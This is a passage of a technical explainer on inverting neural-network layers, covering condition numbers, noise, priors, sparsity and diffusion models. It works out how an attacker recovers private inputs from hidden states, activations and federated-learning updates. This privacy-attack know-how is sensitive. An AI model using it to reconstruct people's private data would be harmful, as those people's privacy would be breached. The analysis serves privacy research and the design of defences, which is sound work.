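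If the key matrix of Llama 3 8B has full rank, the estimate is expected to retain 1,024/4,096, or a quarter, of the input's squared length. It misses the other three quarters, so the relative error (the length of the error divided by the length of the input) is √0.75, or about 0.87. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here it equals the length of the estimate divided by the length of the input, which is √0.25 = 0.5.

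When n is large, the share recovered from an individual input barely differs from this average. Bell (2026) states in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* that this share follows a Beta distribution with parameters r/2 and (n − r)/2. For the Llama layer, the standard deviation is slightly under one percentage point, so almost every input with no preferred direction would have a share between 22% and 28%.

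The table applies the rule to several layers, assuming that each has the highest rank its shape allows.

| Layer | Rank | Inputs | Expected share recovered | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 3 | 67% | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Vision Transformer Small, 16×16 patches | 384 | 768 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, keys | 1,024 | 4,096 | 25% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
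| gpt-oss, keys | 512 | 2,880 | 18% | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 small, keys of one head | 64 | 768 | 8% | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| LightSplit, strongest compression | 128 | 4,096 | 3% | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The errors and similarities correspond to the expected share. Values for individual inputs in the running example vary widely around them because the example has only three dimensions. The recovered share is 8/11, or 73%, for (3, 1, 1) and 100% for (1, 2, 3).

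### Why real data depart from the rule

Real inputs do have preferred directions. What matters then is whether those directions lie in the row space. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the data, and let the trace of a matrix be the sum of its diagonal entries. The recovered share of the total squared length is

trace(W⁺WC) / trace(C)

If C is a multiple of the identity, this fraction is rank/n. Otherwise it can be anything from 0, when all the data lie in the null space, to 1, when they all lie in the row space.

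The share of variance a layer keeps can differ greatly from the rule's prediction, even when the data spread over many directions. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) examined a language model whose state has 2,496 almost uncorrelated entries. In that model, 1,131 directions held 90% of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean state. The rule predicts that a layer of rank 1,131 would keep 45% of the variance. A layer that kept exactly those directions would keep 90%, while one that kept only the other 1,365 would keep 10% despite its higher rank.

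Preferred directions can also differ between groups of inputs. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that in the first and last few layers of multilingual models, relatively few directions captured 95% of each language's hidden states, and that this effect was strongest for Japanese and Korean. The same layer could therefore reveal more about text in one language than in another.

The rule can still work reasonably well when data has strongly preferred directions. Bell trained a language model of width 768 and identified the 128 directions in which small changes to the hidden state affected predictions most. The rule predicts that these directions contain 128/768, or 16.7%, of the squared distance between the hidden states of different prompts. The measured shares were 16.2%, 12.6% and 12.5% at three layers. Across ten existing models, distances within 128 such directions also roughly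 followed the rule, even though the hidden states had clearly preferred directions. Bell treats this as an empirical pattern that the theorem doesn't fully explain.

Training can make a layer suppress the largest parts of its input. Language models often have a few hidden-state entries that are far larger than the rest. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) found between 5 and 10 such entries in each of four models, with values of up to 3,920. Their scores imply that, in the layer where the effect was strongest, the value matrix typically gave these entries 28% to 43% of the squared weight of an average entry. The key matrices reduced the weight much less, but the large entries lay unusually close to directions that those matrices almost eliminate.

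Because the weights on these entries are small but not zero, an attacker with exact outputs could still recover any part of the entries that lies in the row space. But software that treats small singular values as zero could discard much of them, and because the entries are so large, the reconstruction would also lose a large share of the input's squared length.

The recovered share, even when accurately measured, may be a poor guide to what an attacker learns. For example, a greyscale image patch might have pixel values that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A layer that outputs only the average brightness preserves 0.25/0.26, or 96%, of the patch's squared length, but the pseudoinverse returns a plain grey square.

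In LightSplit, by contrast, the networks kept more than 95% of their original accuracy at the strongest compression, even though the rule gives a recovered share of only 3%. A random projection roughly preserves the relative distances between vectors, so images of the same class stay close together. The clients' layers also adapt to the projection during training. Cihangiroglu and colleagues warn that projection alone gives only limited privacy, because details of individual images can also survive, and a server with similar data can train a decoder to exploit them.

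## How much do noise and rounding spoil the recovery?

The recovery formulas so far assume the attacker has the exact output. Real outputs contain small errors because computers round numbers and some systems add random noise for privacy. Even when a matrix is invertible, inverting it can turn these small errors into very large ones in the recovered input.

### How inversion magnifies errors

Suppose the attacker sees y + e, where e is the error. Multiplying by W⁺ gives W⁺y + W⁺e, so the estimate is off by

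W⁺e = (u₁ᵀe / σ₁)v₁ + … + (uᵣᵀe / σᵣ)vᵣ

The pseudoinverse divides the error along each output direction by the matching singular value. If the layer shrinks an input direction by a factor of 1,000, undoing this also multiplies the error by 1,000.

For example, W = [1 0; 0 0.001] has singular values 1 and 0.001, and it maps (3, 2) to (3, 0.002). Without noise, the inverse recovers (3, 2) exactly. If noise adds 0.01 to each output, the attacker sees (3.01, 0.012), and the inverse returns (3.01, 12). The error is 0.01 in the first entry and 10 in the second.

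Tall layers partly protect the attacker's estimate from noise, because W⁺ removes any part of the error that is perpendicular to all possible outputs. Random noise spreads evenly over the 128,256 dimensions of Llama 3 8B's logits, but only the noise within a 4,096-dimensional subspace affects the estimate, so W⁺ removes about 97% of the squared noise.

### The condition number

The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, σ₁/σᵣ. (Some papers, such as *Phase transitions in the condition number distribution of Gaussian random matrices* (2014), square the singular values first, which gives κ².) It limits how much inversion can magnify relative error. Write ‖y‖ for the length of y. The error in the estimate is at most ‖e‖/σᵣ, and the estimate itself is at least ‖y‖/σ₁ long, so

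‖W⁺e‖ / ‖W⁺y‖ ≤ κ · ‖e‖ / ‖y‖

The running example has κ = √3, or about 1.7, so it barely magnifies errors. The matrix with singular values 1 and 0.001 has κ = 1,000. In the example above, it turned a 0.5% error in the output into a 277% error in the estimate, where the bound was 471%.

The determinant is a poor guide to how much noise and rounding spoil the recovery. A square matrix has no inverse exactly when its determinant is zero, but the determinant can be tiny even when the matrix is easy to invert. Its absolute value is the product of all the singular values, while the condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest. For example, a 100 by 100 matrix with 0.1 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a determinant of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a condition number of 1.

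The Wilson matrix, a classic test case from the 1940s, shows the opposite problem:

[10 7 8 7; 7 5 6 5; 8 6 10 9; 7 5 9 10]

The matrix with rows (10, 7, 8, 7), (7, 5, 6, 5), (8, 6, 10, 9) and (7, 5, 9, 10) has determinant 1, but its condition number is about 3,000. It maps (1, 1, 1, 1) to (32, 23, 33, 31). If noise changes each output entry by 0.1, giving (32.1, 22.9, 33.1, 30.9), the inverse returns (9.2, −12.6, 4.5, −1.1).

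The condition number doesn't depend on the overall scale of W. When the noise has a fixed size, the error in the recovered input depends on the singular values themselves. The diagonal matrix with every diagonal entry equal to 0.1 has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible, but inverting it multiplies any noise by 10.

### Rounding and the shape of the layer

Rounding changes a number by up to about 0.05% in float16, a 16-bit format; 0.4% in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many language models use; and 6% in a common 8-bit format. The bound on the attacker's relative error therefore reaches 100% at condition numbers of 2,048, 256 and 16 respectively. These are worst cases, because rounding errors usually spread over many directions instead of falling only along the weakest one.

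If an attacker can collect several outputs for the same input, averaging them reduces the error from random noise. Averaging 10,000 outputs, each with fresh noise, would reduce a typical error of 10 to 0.1. Averaging doesn't reduce rounding error, because rounding gives the same result every time.

For large random matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts κ close to (1 + √q)/(1 − √q), where q is the shorter side divided by the longer one. This formula gives no finite value for square matrices, where q = 1. For n × n matrices with normally distributed entries, *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices* (2008) gives the expected logarithm of κ as about log n + 1.54, so κ is typically around 4.7n. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) notes that many results about random matrices don't depend on the particular distribution of the entries.

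The table applies these formulas to the shapes of real layers. For the wide layers, the error is relative to the row-space part of the input.

| Layer | Outputs × inputs | Typical κ if random | Maximum relative error from bfloat16 rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, logits | 128,256 × 4,096 | 1.4 | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss, keys | 512 × 2,880 | 2.5 | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, keys | 1,024 × 4,096 | 3 | 1.2% |
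| Vision Transformer Large, 16×16 patches | 1,024 × 768 | 14 | 5% |
| Vision Transformer Base, 16×16 patches | 768 × 768 | 3,600 | over 100% |

Square layers are by far the most sensitive to noise and rounding, but a few extra outputs help a lot. Adding 32 outputs to the 768 in the last row would reduce the typical condition number from 3,600 to about 98.

*Enhancing the Power of Cardinal's Algorithm* (2016) describes even square random matrices as well conditioned, "possibly with a grain of salt". That is reasonable in 64-bit arithmetic, where inverting a matrix with a condition number of 3,600 loses about 4 of roughly 16 significant digits. A bfloat16 number has only two or three significant digits, so the same loss would leave none.

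### Measurements of trained layers

Training changes the singular values, and the few published measurements suggest that it usually makes the conditioning of attention layers somewhat worse. Staats and colleagues found that the key and value matrices of Llama 3.1 8B have singular values both above and below the range expected for random matrices of that shape, so their condition numbers exceed the 3 in the table. The directions with the smallest singular values also aligned unusually well with principal directions of the layer's real inputs. Noise can therefore obscure directions along which real inputs vary, though the alignment alone doesn't show how much they vary.

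Fan's measurements of Qwen3-0.6B allow a rough estimate of how much inversion amplifies noise. The stable rank was 44.1 for the key matrices and 145.5 for the value matrices, compared with about 258 for random ones. The largest singular value is therefore about 4.8 times the root-mean-square one for key matrices and 2.7 times for value matrices, against 2 for random matrices. In the query matrices, the weakest 106 of 1,024 directions account for at most 1% of the squared singular values, so the largest singular value is at least 15 times a typical one in that group. Inverting these matrices would noticeably amplify noise in the weak directions, and a few directions could be much worse than these averages suggest.

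Conditioning can also change during training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* tracked a 12-layer model in which the condition numbers of some attention matrices rose to between 100,000 and 1,000,000 in the first 10,000 steps, then settled at much lower values by step 15,000. An attacker with bfloat16 outputs from one of the early checkpoints could have been unable to recover some directions at all, even though the matrices had full rank throughout.

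The final layer is much easier to invert. The smallest singular value that *AdaDecode* measured for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.45, so inverting that layer shrinks absolute errors in every direction.

Some engineers rely on good conditioning for purposes unrelated to attacks. Graef and Wasielewski (2025), in *Slim attention*, halve the memory that certain language models need by storing only the keys and computing the values from them. The method is mathematically exact, but its accuracy in practice depends on how well the key matrix can be inverted. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) proposes starting each head's query and key matrices with perpendicular rows or columns of length 1, which gives them a condition number of exactly 1. This is meant to make training more stable, but a layer that kept this property would also let an attacker recover the row-space part of its input without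 amplifying noise.

### Truncation and ridge regularisation

An attacker can reduce the damage from noise by giving up on the directions it affects most. Truncation drops every singular value below a cut-off and applies the pseudoinverse formula to the k that remain:

x̂ = (u₁ᵀy / σ₁)v₁ + … + (uₖᵀy / σₖ)vₖ

Here y is the output the attacker sees, including noise. In the example with the output (3.01, 0.012), dropping the singular value 0.001 gives (3.01, 0) as the recovered input. The second entry is now wrong by 2 instead of 10. But because the attacker has treated a weak direction as part of the null space, they would recover nothing about it even from a noiseless output.

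Ridge regularisation reduces the weak directions gradually. It picks the input that minimises ‖Wx − y‖² + λ‖x‖², where the positive number λ sets the penalty for long estimates. The solution is

x̂ = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹Wᵀy

Ridge regression multiplies the output along each direction by σᵢ/(σᵢ² + λ) instead of 1/σᵢ. This factor is close to 1/σᵢ when σᵢ² is much larger than λ, and falls towards zero as σᵢ² shrinks far below λ. No direction's noise grows by more than a factor of 1/(2√λ). With λ = 0.0001, the estimate in the example is about (3.01, 0.12). But ridge also pulls every component towards zero, including those the attacker could have recovered accurately, so the estimate no longer reproduces the output exactly.

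Both methods require the attacker to choose a number, and the best choice depends on how large the noise is compared with the input. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) derives the best attack when the input's entries are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance s², and the noise has variance τ². In that case, ridge with λ = τ²/s² has the lowest expected squared error of any method. As the noise goes to zero, its estimate approaches the pseudoinverse's.

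Adding λ also makes the calculation more stable. The condition number of WᵀW is κ², so software that forms this matrix first makes a poorly conditioned problem much worse. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) gives an example from training that involves inverting a 768 by 768 matrix computed from a layer's gradient. Adding 10⁻⁸ to each diagonal entry reduced the matrix's condition number from about 2 million to 470,000, but inverting it in low precision was still unreliable. An attacker can avoid this problem by using 64-bit arithmetic, but that can't restore digits the model's owner has rounded away.

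### Numerical rank

The numerical rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above a chosen cut-off. NumPy's default cut-off is the product of σ₁, the matrix's larger dimension, and the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. For a 768 by 768 matrix in 32-bit arithmetic, that is about σ₁/11,000. A typical random matrix of this size has a condition number of 3,600, so its smallest singular value is σ₁/3,600, which is above the cut-off, and the matrix counts as full rank. Even so, rounding its outputs to bfloat16 could introduce errors larger than the signal in the weakest directions.

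The same rule fails at lower precision. With float16, it would set the cut-off at three quarters of σ₁. The bfloat16 cut-off would be six times σ₁, which would give every matrix of this size rank zero. Standard software reports the rank of the stored weights, but an attacker needs a cut-off based on the errors in the outputs.

In practice, researchers choose much higher cut-offs than NumPy's. When Pattichis and colleagues inverted image classifiers, they suggested dropping enough singular values to keep the condition number below a limit such as 100. Hwang and colleagues ignored directions whose squared singular value was less than a ten-thousandth of the largest, which also limits the condition number to 100. They used this cut-off to tighten a lower bound on the attacker's error, but an attacker with exact outputs could recover the input along some of the ignored directions and might achieve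 an error below the tightened bound.

### How small can the error be?

Suppose each output has independent noise from a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ², and W has full column rank. The noise along each output direction then also has variance τ², so the expected squared length of the pseudoinverse's error is

τ²(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²)

For singular values 1 and 0.001 and τ = 0.01, this is 0.0001 × (1 + 1,000,000), or about 100.

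No unbiased method has a smaller expected squared error than the pseudoinverse. A method is unbiased if, for every input, its estimates average out to that input over many draws of the noise. A method that multiplies the output by a matrix L is unbiased when LW = I. If L = W⁺ + D, then DW = 0, because W⁺W = I too. The rows of D are therefore perpendicular to the columns of W, and also to the rows of W⁺, which are combinations of those columns. The expected squared error is τ² times the sum of the squared entries of L. Because the rows of D and W⁺ are perpendicular, this sum is the sum for W⁺ plus the sum for D, so the error is smallest when D = 0 and L = W⁺.

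The Cramér–Rao bound extends this to all unbiased methods. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of different outputs depend on the input. For a linear layer with this noise, the matrix is WᵀW/τ², and the diagonal entries of its inverse add up to the expression above.

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, applied this idea to neural networks, replacing W with the matrix of the network's derivatives at the input. They summarised the Fisher information in a single number, dFIL, which is the average of the matrix's diagonal entries. An unbiased attacker's mean squared error per entry is at least 1/dFIL. For a linear layer, that floor is

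nτ² / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

This is valid but can be far too low, because large singular values dominate the sum. In the example it gives 0.0002 per entry, while the best unbiased attack has an error of 50 per entry.

#### Why prior knowledge beats the floor

The Cramér–Rao bound doesn't apply to biased methods. For example, an attacker who knows that the inputs have mean zero and variance 1 can ignore the output and always guess zero. This method is biased because the guess is the same for every input, but its expected squared error for the second entry is 1, compared with 100 for the pseudoinverse.

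Maeng and colleagues demonstrated this with random inputs of 784 entries and a standard deviation of 0.05. They used a random matrix to map each input to 10,000 outputs, then added noise. The error of an unbiased attack matched the Cramér–Rao bound. An attack that also used the input's distribution had an error below the bound. As the noise increased, that error levelled off at 0.05², the error from always guessing the mean.

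To cover such attackers, they used the van Trees inequality, which adds the information in the input's distribution to the information in the output. For inputs with variance s² from a bell curve, the floor becomes 1/(dFIL + 1/s²) per entry. Hwang and colleagues used a version that treats each direction separately, which gives a floor on the total squared error of

1/(σ₁²/τ² + 1/s²) + … + 1/(σₙ²/τ² + 1/s²)

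In the example with s = 1, the two terms are 0.0001 and 0.99. Seeing the output almost eliminates the attacker's uncertainty about the first entry but reduces the expected squared error for the second by only 1%. Ridge with the best λ reaches this floor exactly.

The two bounds also differed in tests on images. Hwang and colleagues varied how unevenly a linear layer scaled different directions while keeping the sum of its squared singular values constant. As the layer became more uneven, reconstruction became harder and their bound rose, while the dFIL bound stayed flat. Their bound also covers noiseless layers that have a null space. For these layers, if the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the bound equals the null space's share of the variance, 1 − rank/n, matching the rule for the pseudoinverse.

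For real data, the defender has to estimate how much the input's distribution reveals, and an underestimate makes the floor too high. Maeng and colleagues saw this happen on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They had added a little noise to the images so that the theory would apply, and when that noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, an attack's error fell below the estimated floor. Even a correct floor applies only to the average error over all inputs, so an attacker may reconstruct a particular photograph with an error well below it.

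## Can knowledge about the data restore what the layer discarded?

The output of a wide layer could have come from any input in a flat set, and an attacker who knows something about the data can often narrow down which one it was. In the running example, the output (4, 2) could have come from any input of the form (2, 0, 2) + t(1, 1, −1). If the attacker knows that every customer's income x₁ is three times their spending x₂, only t = 1 fits, so the true input is (3, 1, 1).

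Knowledge about the data can restore what the layer discarded if no two realistic inputs produce the same output, even if other inputs do. The most powerful knowledge of this kind is a finite list of possible inputs, such as the embeddings of a language model's vocabulary, because an attacker can run each one through the layer and compare the result with the observed output.

Usually the attacker knows only that some inputs are more common than others. The best single guess is then either the most likely candidate or the average of the candidates weighted by their likelihood. The pseudoinverse returns the shortest candidate, which matches both guesses if the data follow a bell curve centred on zero and equally wide in every direction, but few real datasets do.

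### Using the mean and covariance

Suppose the attacker has collected similar data and knows its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each entry, and the other numbers measure how pairs of entries vary together. (This Σ is unrelated to the matrix of singular values.)

A linear estimate starts from the mean and corrects it according to how far the output is from its own average, Wμ:

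x̂ = μ + K(y − Wμ)

The error is x − x̂ = (I − KW)(x − μ). For the best choice of K, this error is uncorrelated with the output, since the attacker could otherwise use the correlation to improve the estimate. The average of the error times (y − Wμ)ᵀ is ΣWᵀ − KWΣWᵀ. Setting this to zero gives KWΣWᵀ = ΣWᵀ, which K = ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁺ solves. The best linear estimate is therefore

x̂ = μ + ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁺(y − Wμ)

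If μ = 0 and Σ = s²I, the factors of s² cancel and the estimate becomes Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺y = W⁺y. The pseudoinverse is therefore the special case in which the attacker knows nothing that distinguishes one input direction from another. If the output contains independent noise of variance τ², the attacker adds τ²I to WΣWᵀ before inverting it.

In the running example, suppose the average customer is (2, 1, 1) and the three entries are independent, with variances 4, 1 and 1. The average output is then (3, 2), so an output of (4, 2) is 1 above average in its first entry. The formula assigns most of this excess to x₁, which varies most, and gives (2.89, 0.89, 1.11) as the estimated input. The table compares this estimate with simpler guesses.

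| Method | Estimate | Squared error for (3, 1, 1) | Expected squared error over all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the mean, ignore the output | (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 6 |
| Pseudoinverse | (2, 0, 2) | 3 | 3.33 |
| Mean plus pseudoinverse of y − Wμ | (2.67, 0.67, 1.33) | 0.33 | 2 |
| Mean and covariance | (2.89, 0.89, 1.11) | 0.04 | 1.33 |

The last three estimates all reproduce the output exactly, so they differ only in their null-space parts. The covariance helps because the null-space part of these customers' data is correlated with the row-space part. Without such a correlation, the formula uses the null-space part of the mean as its estimate of the missing part.

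Unlike the pseudoinverse, this estimate doesn't depend on the choice of units, because Σ changes with them.

Inaccurate statistics about the data can produce a worse estimate than using none. An attacker who wrongly believed that the mean was (2, 0, 4), with equal variances, would estimate the input as (1.33, −0.67, 2.67). That estimate has a squared error of 8.33, compared with 3 for the plain pseudoinverse.

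When the data follow a bell curve, this method has the lowest possible expected squared error. For other data, a nonlinear method can do much better.

### Sparse inputs

A vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero. In the running example, the sparse input (0, 0, 5) produces the output (5, 5), from which the pseudoinverse returns about (1.67, 1.67, 3.33). It spreads the 5 over all three entries because it minimises the sum of squares, which one large entry increases more than several medium ones.

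An attacker who expects a sparse input can minimise the sum of the absolute values instead. For the candidates (t, t, 5 − t), this sum is 5 + t when t is between 0 and 5, and larger than 5 when t is outside that range. The minimum is therefore at t = 0, which gives (0, 0, 5) exactly.

*Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2004) gives a condition under which the true input has the smallest sum of absolute values among all inputs that produce the same output. Let T be the set of positions where the true input is nonzero, and let h be any nonzero vector in the null space. Outside T, where the input is zero, adding h increases the sum by the absolute values of h there. Inside T, adding h can reduce the sum by at most the absolute values of h there. The true input therefore has the smallest sum if every h has more of its total absolute value outside T than inside.

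The null vector (1, 1, −1) meets this condition for any single position, since 1 is less than 2, but not for any two positions. Minimising the sum therefore recovers every input with one nonzero entry. It fails on (5, 5, 0), which also produces (5, 5). It also fails on (3, 1, 1), for which it returns (2, 0, 2), as the pseudoinverse does.

#### How many outputs are enough?

Candes and colleagues studied signals of n entries, of which k are nonzero at unknown positions. The observer sees m randomly chosen frequencies of the signal, each of which is a weighted sum of all its entries. If n is prime, any m ≥ 2k frequencies determine the signal, but finding it by trying every possible set of positions takes far too long. Minimising the sum of absolute values is fast, and they proved that it recovers the signal exactly, with high probability, if m is at least about

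29.6(M + 1) · k · log n

The chance of failure is at most a constant times n⁻ᴹ, so a larger M gives a stronger guarantee but requires more outputs.

The constant is very conservative. For 4,096 entries, 1,024 frequencies and M = 1, the formula covers only signals with at most two nonzero entries. In experiments with signals of a few hundred to a few thousand entries, the method succeeded more than 90% of the time when k was at most m/8, which would be 128 here, and more than half the time when k was at most m/4.

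Many kinds of real data are nearly sparse after a change of coordinates, though few are exactly sparse. A photograph, for example, has a few large wavelet coefficients (which describe its detail at different scales) and many tiny ones. *Compressed Sensing* (Donoho) showed that a number of random outputs proportional to k log n allows a reconstruction about as accurate as one built from the k largest coefficients, without knowing in advance which ones those are. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) found that, in general, no other choice of the same number of linear measurements gives higher accuracy.

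Candes and colleagues also compared this approach with the shortest solution on a standard test image for medical scanners. They kept only the frequencies along 22 lines through the centre of the frequency plane. The shortest image that fits these frequencies sets the missing ones to zero, and it had severe artefacts. The test image consists of flat regions, so most differences between neighbouring pixels are zero. Minimising the total size of those differences reproduced the image exactly.

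These guarantees need W to be random or to resemble a random matrix in the right way, and having many outputs isn't enough. Candès and colleagues give the example of a signal with √n equally spaced spikes, whose Fourier transform is zero at every frequency except multiples of √n. If the signal has 1,024 entries, an observer could measure 992 of the 1,024 frequencies and get zero each time. A trained layer might have similar blind spots, so an attacker can't assume the theorems apply.

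### ARES, an attack that relies on sparsity

An attacker who chooses the weights can make them random. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which clients train a shared model on private data and send updates to a server. It assumes a malicious server that sets the weights and extracts hidden activations from the updates. The server must then recover the input from an activation produced by a linear layer followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

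ARES fills the first layer with random weights and treats the ReLU as a scaled linear step plus noise. It expresses images and audio as sums of cosine waves, which makes them nearly sparse, and derives a similar set of coordinates for text from public token embeddings. It then looks for coefficients that have a small sum of absolute values and approximately reproduce the activation.

Gong and colleagues compare this approach with the pseudoinverse only visually and give no error figure for the pseudoinverse result. They take the pseudoinverse of the weights, using the part of the ReLU that leaves its input unchanged, and show an image that doesn't faithfully match the original.

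The numerical comparisons are between ARES and other attacks, scored by PSNR. Every extra 10 points of PSNR means a tenfold smaller mean squared error. On batches of 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, ARES scored 92.27, a typical error of less than 0.01 brightness levels out of 255. The best of the other attacks in the main comparison scored 21.33, a typical error of about 22 levels. On batches of 256, whose images are harder to separate, ARES scored 37.08 and the best other attack scored 15.08.

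The near-perfect scores come from a convolutional network whose first layer applies 12 filters at every pixel, giving 12 outputs for every three colour values. Even if the ReLU erases half of them, about six equations remain for three unknowns. Ordinary least squares on those equations might recover much of the image without assuming sparsity, so the scores do not show that sparsity restored information lost to a null space.

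Gong and colleagues also tested a fully connected network whose first layer has 512 outputs, which is very wide for a CIFAR-10 photograph of 3,072 numbers. But ARES recovers some of these images directly from the updates, without inverting an activation, so its overall scores don't isolate the effect of sparsity either. A cleaner test would apply the pseudoinverse and the sparse method to the same activations from a wide layer and report both errors.

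### Filling in the null space with a generative model

A generative image model captures far more about what photographs look like than sparsity does, and an attacker can use it to choose the null-space part of the input, which the layer discarded.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, developed a method for repairing damaged images that does this without retraining the model. They use a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step the model produces a guess x̄ of the finished image. The method keeps only the null-space part of that guess and takes the row-space part from the output:

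x̂ = W⁺y + (I − W⁺W)x̄

It then adds back less noise and repeats the process, so the model can try to make the two parts fit together. The result x̂ satisfies Wx̂ = y whatever the model guesses. In the running example with output (4, 2), suppose the model guesses (4, 1, 1), which would produce (5, 2). The null-space part of this guess is (1.33, 1.33, −1.33), and adding it to (2, 0, 2) gives (3.33, 1.33, 0.67), which produces (4, 2) as required.

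Wang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs. In one task, a known matrix reduced each image to a quarter as many numbers, the same ratio as in the key layer of Llama 3 8B. The pseudoinverse reached a PSNR of 15.65 and the diffusion method 21.66, a fourfold reduction in squared error. Both reconstructions have the same row-space part, so all the improvement came from the null space. In another task, filling in pixels hidden by text, the diffusion method raised the PSNR from 14.52 to 32.06, since the surrounding pixels usually reveal a lot about the hidden ones.

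Holding the row-space part fixed also preserves any noise in it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a version that corrects that part less strongly when the output is noisy.

Attackers can use similar models on representations from deeper layers, where no simple pseudoinverse exists. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) used a pretrained diffusion model to reconstruct images from the intermediate representations of large vision models, and got better results than earlier attacks.

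### Is a plausible reconstruction a privacy breach?

The main objection is that the model invents the null-space part. Suppose a layer's output doesn't determine whether a person has a scar. A model trained mostly on faces without scars will draw smooth skin even if the person has a scar, and the picture will still look realistic and fit the output perfectly. On this view, the attacker has only a picture of someone who could have produced the output.

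In medical imaging, an invented detail could lead to a wrong diagnosis. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) calls such details hallucinations and proposes separate maps of the errors in the measured and null-space parts of the reconstruction. Like truncation, the method counts directions with very small singular values as part of the null space. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a realistic reconstruction may contain details that the measurement doesn't support.

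*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) provides evidence for a similar objection about personal records. It examined attacks that use a model's responses to infer a sensitive attribute. In three of four settings, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. A stronger attack did about as well as imputation, which predicts the missing attribute from the person's other attributes without using the model. Its correct guesses shouldn't be counted as leaks if the attacker could already work them out without the model.

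An inference can be a breach without being certain, as long as the output makes it more accurate. In the table of customers above, knowledge of the data alone gives an expected squared error of 6, and the pseudoinverse alone gives 3.33. Combining the output with knowledge of the data reduces the error to 1.33. The attacker could not have reached that accuracy without the output, even though the null-space part of the input has no effect on the output.

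This reply holds for any attack that does better than the same attacker could without the output, so the choice of baseline is crucial. For attacks that reconstruct training data, *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) divides the attack's typical error by that of the best guess from prior knowledge alone. A ratio of 1 means the attacker has gained nothing. For the customers, the ratio is √(1.33/6), or 0.47. Similarly, for attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) recommends running the same attack with and without the explanation while holding everything else fixed.

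Another way to separate the two contributions is to give the attacker a model trained on the wrong kind of data. Jia, Yuan and colleagues reconstructed faces from noisy measurements using a diffusion model trained on bedrooms (*Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, 2026). The model had not been trained on faces, so the features specific to a face must have come from the measurement. The model could still help because different kinds of photographs share local structure, such as smooth surfaces and edges. This only works when the measurement contains enough information, and a bedroom model would be of little use for guessing a face from a handful of numbers.

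The choice of score also matters. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) asked people whether they could recognise images that four attacks had reconstructed from classifiers, using five datasets. It found only a weak correlation between their answers and standard image scores such as PSNR. For faces, a more direct test is whether the reconstruction helps someone pick the right person out of a line-up more often than they could without the layer's output.

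## What changes when a nonlinear step follows the layer?

Networks put nonlinear steps between their linear layers because the layers would otherwise be equivalent to a single matrix. An attacker who sees the output of a nonlinear step has to undo that step before applying the pseudoinverse. Some steps discard no information, but others discard a lot, and what they discard can depend on the input.

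### Steps that are one-to-one

The sigmoid function turns any number z into h = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. It never gives two different numbers the same output, and its inverse is z = log(h/(1 − h)). A layer with full column rank therefore stays injective when a sigmoid follows it. The same is true of tanh, which maps numbers to values between −1 and 1.

However, both functions flatten large values, so inverting them magnifies errors there. For the sigmoid, inversion multiplies a small error in h by 1/(h(1 − h)), which is 4 at z = 0 and about 22,000 at z = 10. The sigmoid turns the running example's output (4, 2) into (0.982, 0.881). An attacker who sees these values to only two decimal places calculates (3.89, 1.99), which is off by 0.11 in the first entry and 0.01 in the second.

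Bfloat16 has no numbers between about 0.996 and 1, so the sigmoid of every z above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1. Large negative values of z can be recovered much more accurately, because bfloat16 numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. Tanh rounds to exactly 1 or −1 beyond about ±3.5, so large values of either sign can't be recovered.

Leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant such as 0.1. An attacker can undo this by dividing the negative outputs by that constant, but with 0.1 this also makes any error in those entries ten times larger. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) note in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that a whole network of such layers is exactly invertible if every weight matrix has full column rank.

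SiLU, which is common in language models, multiplies z by its sigmoid. As z decreases from zero, the output falls below zero and then rises back toward it, so SiLU isn't one-to-one for negative numbers. For example, −0.5 and −2.5 both map to about −0.19.

### ReLU turns equations into inequalities

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive output still gives the attacker an equation, but a zero only reveals that the number before the ReLU was zero or less.

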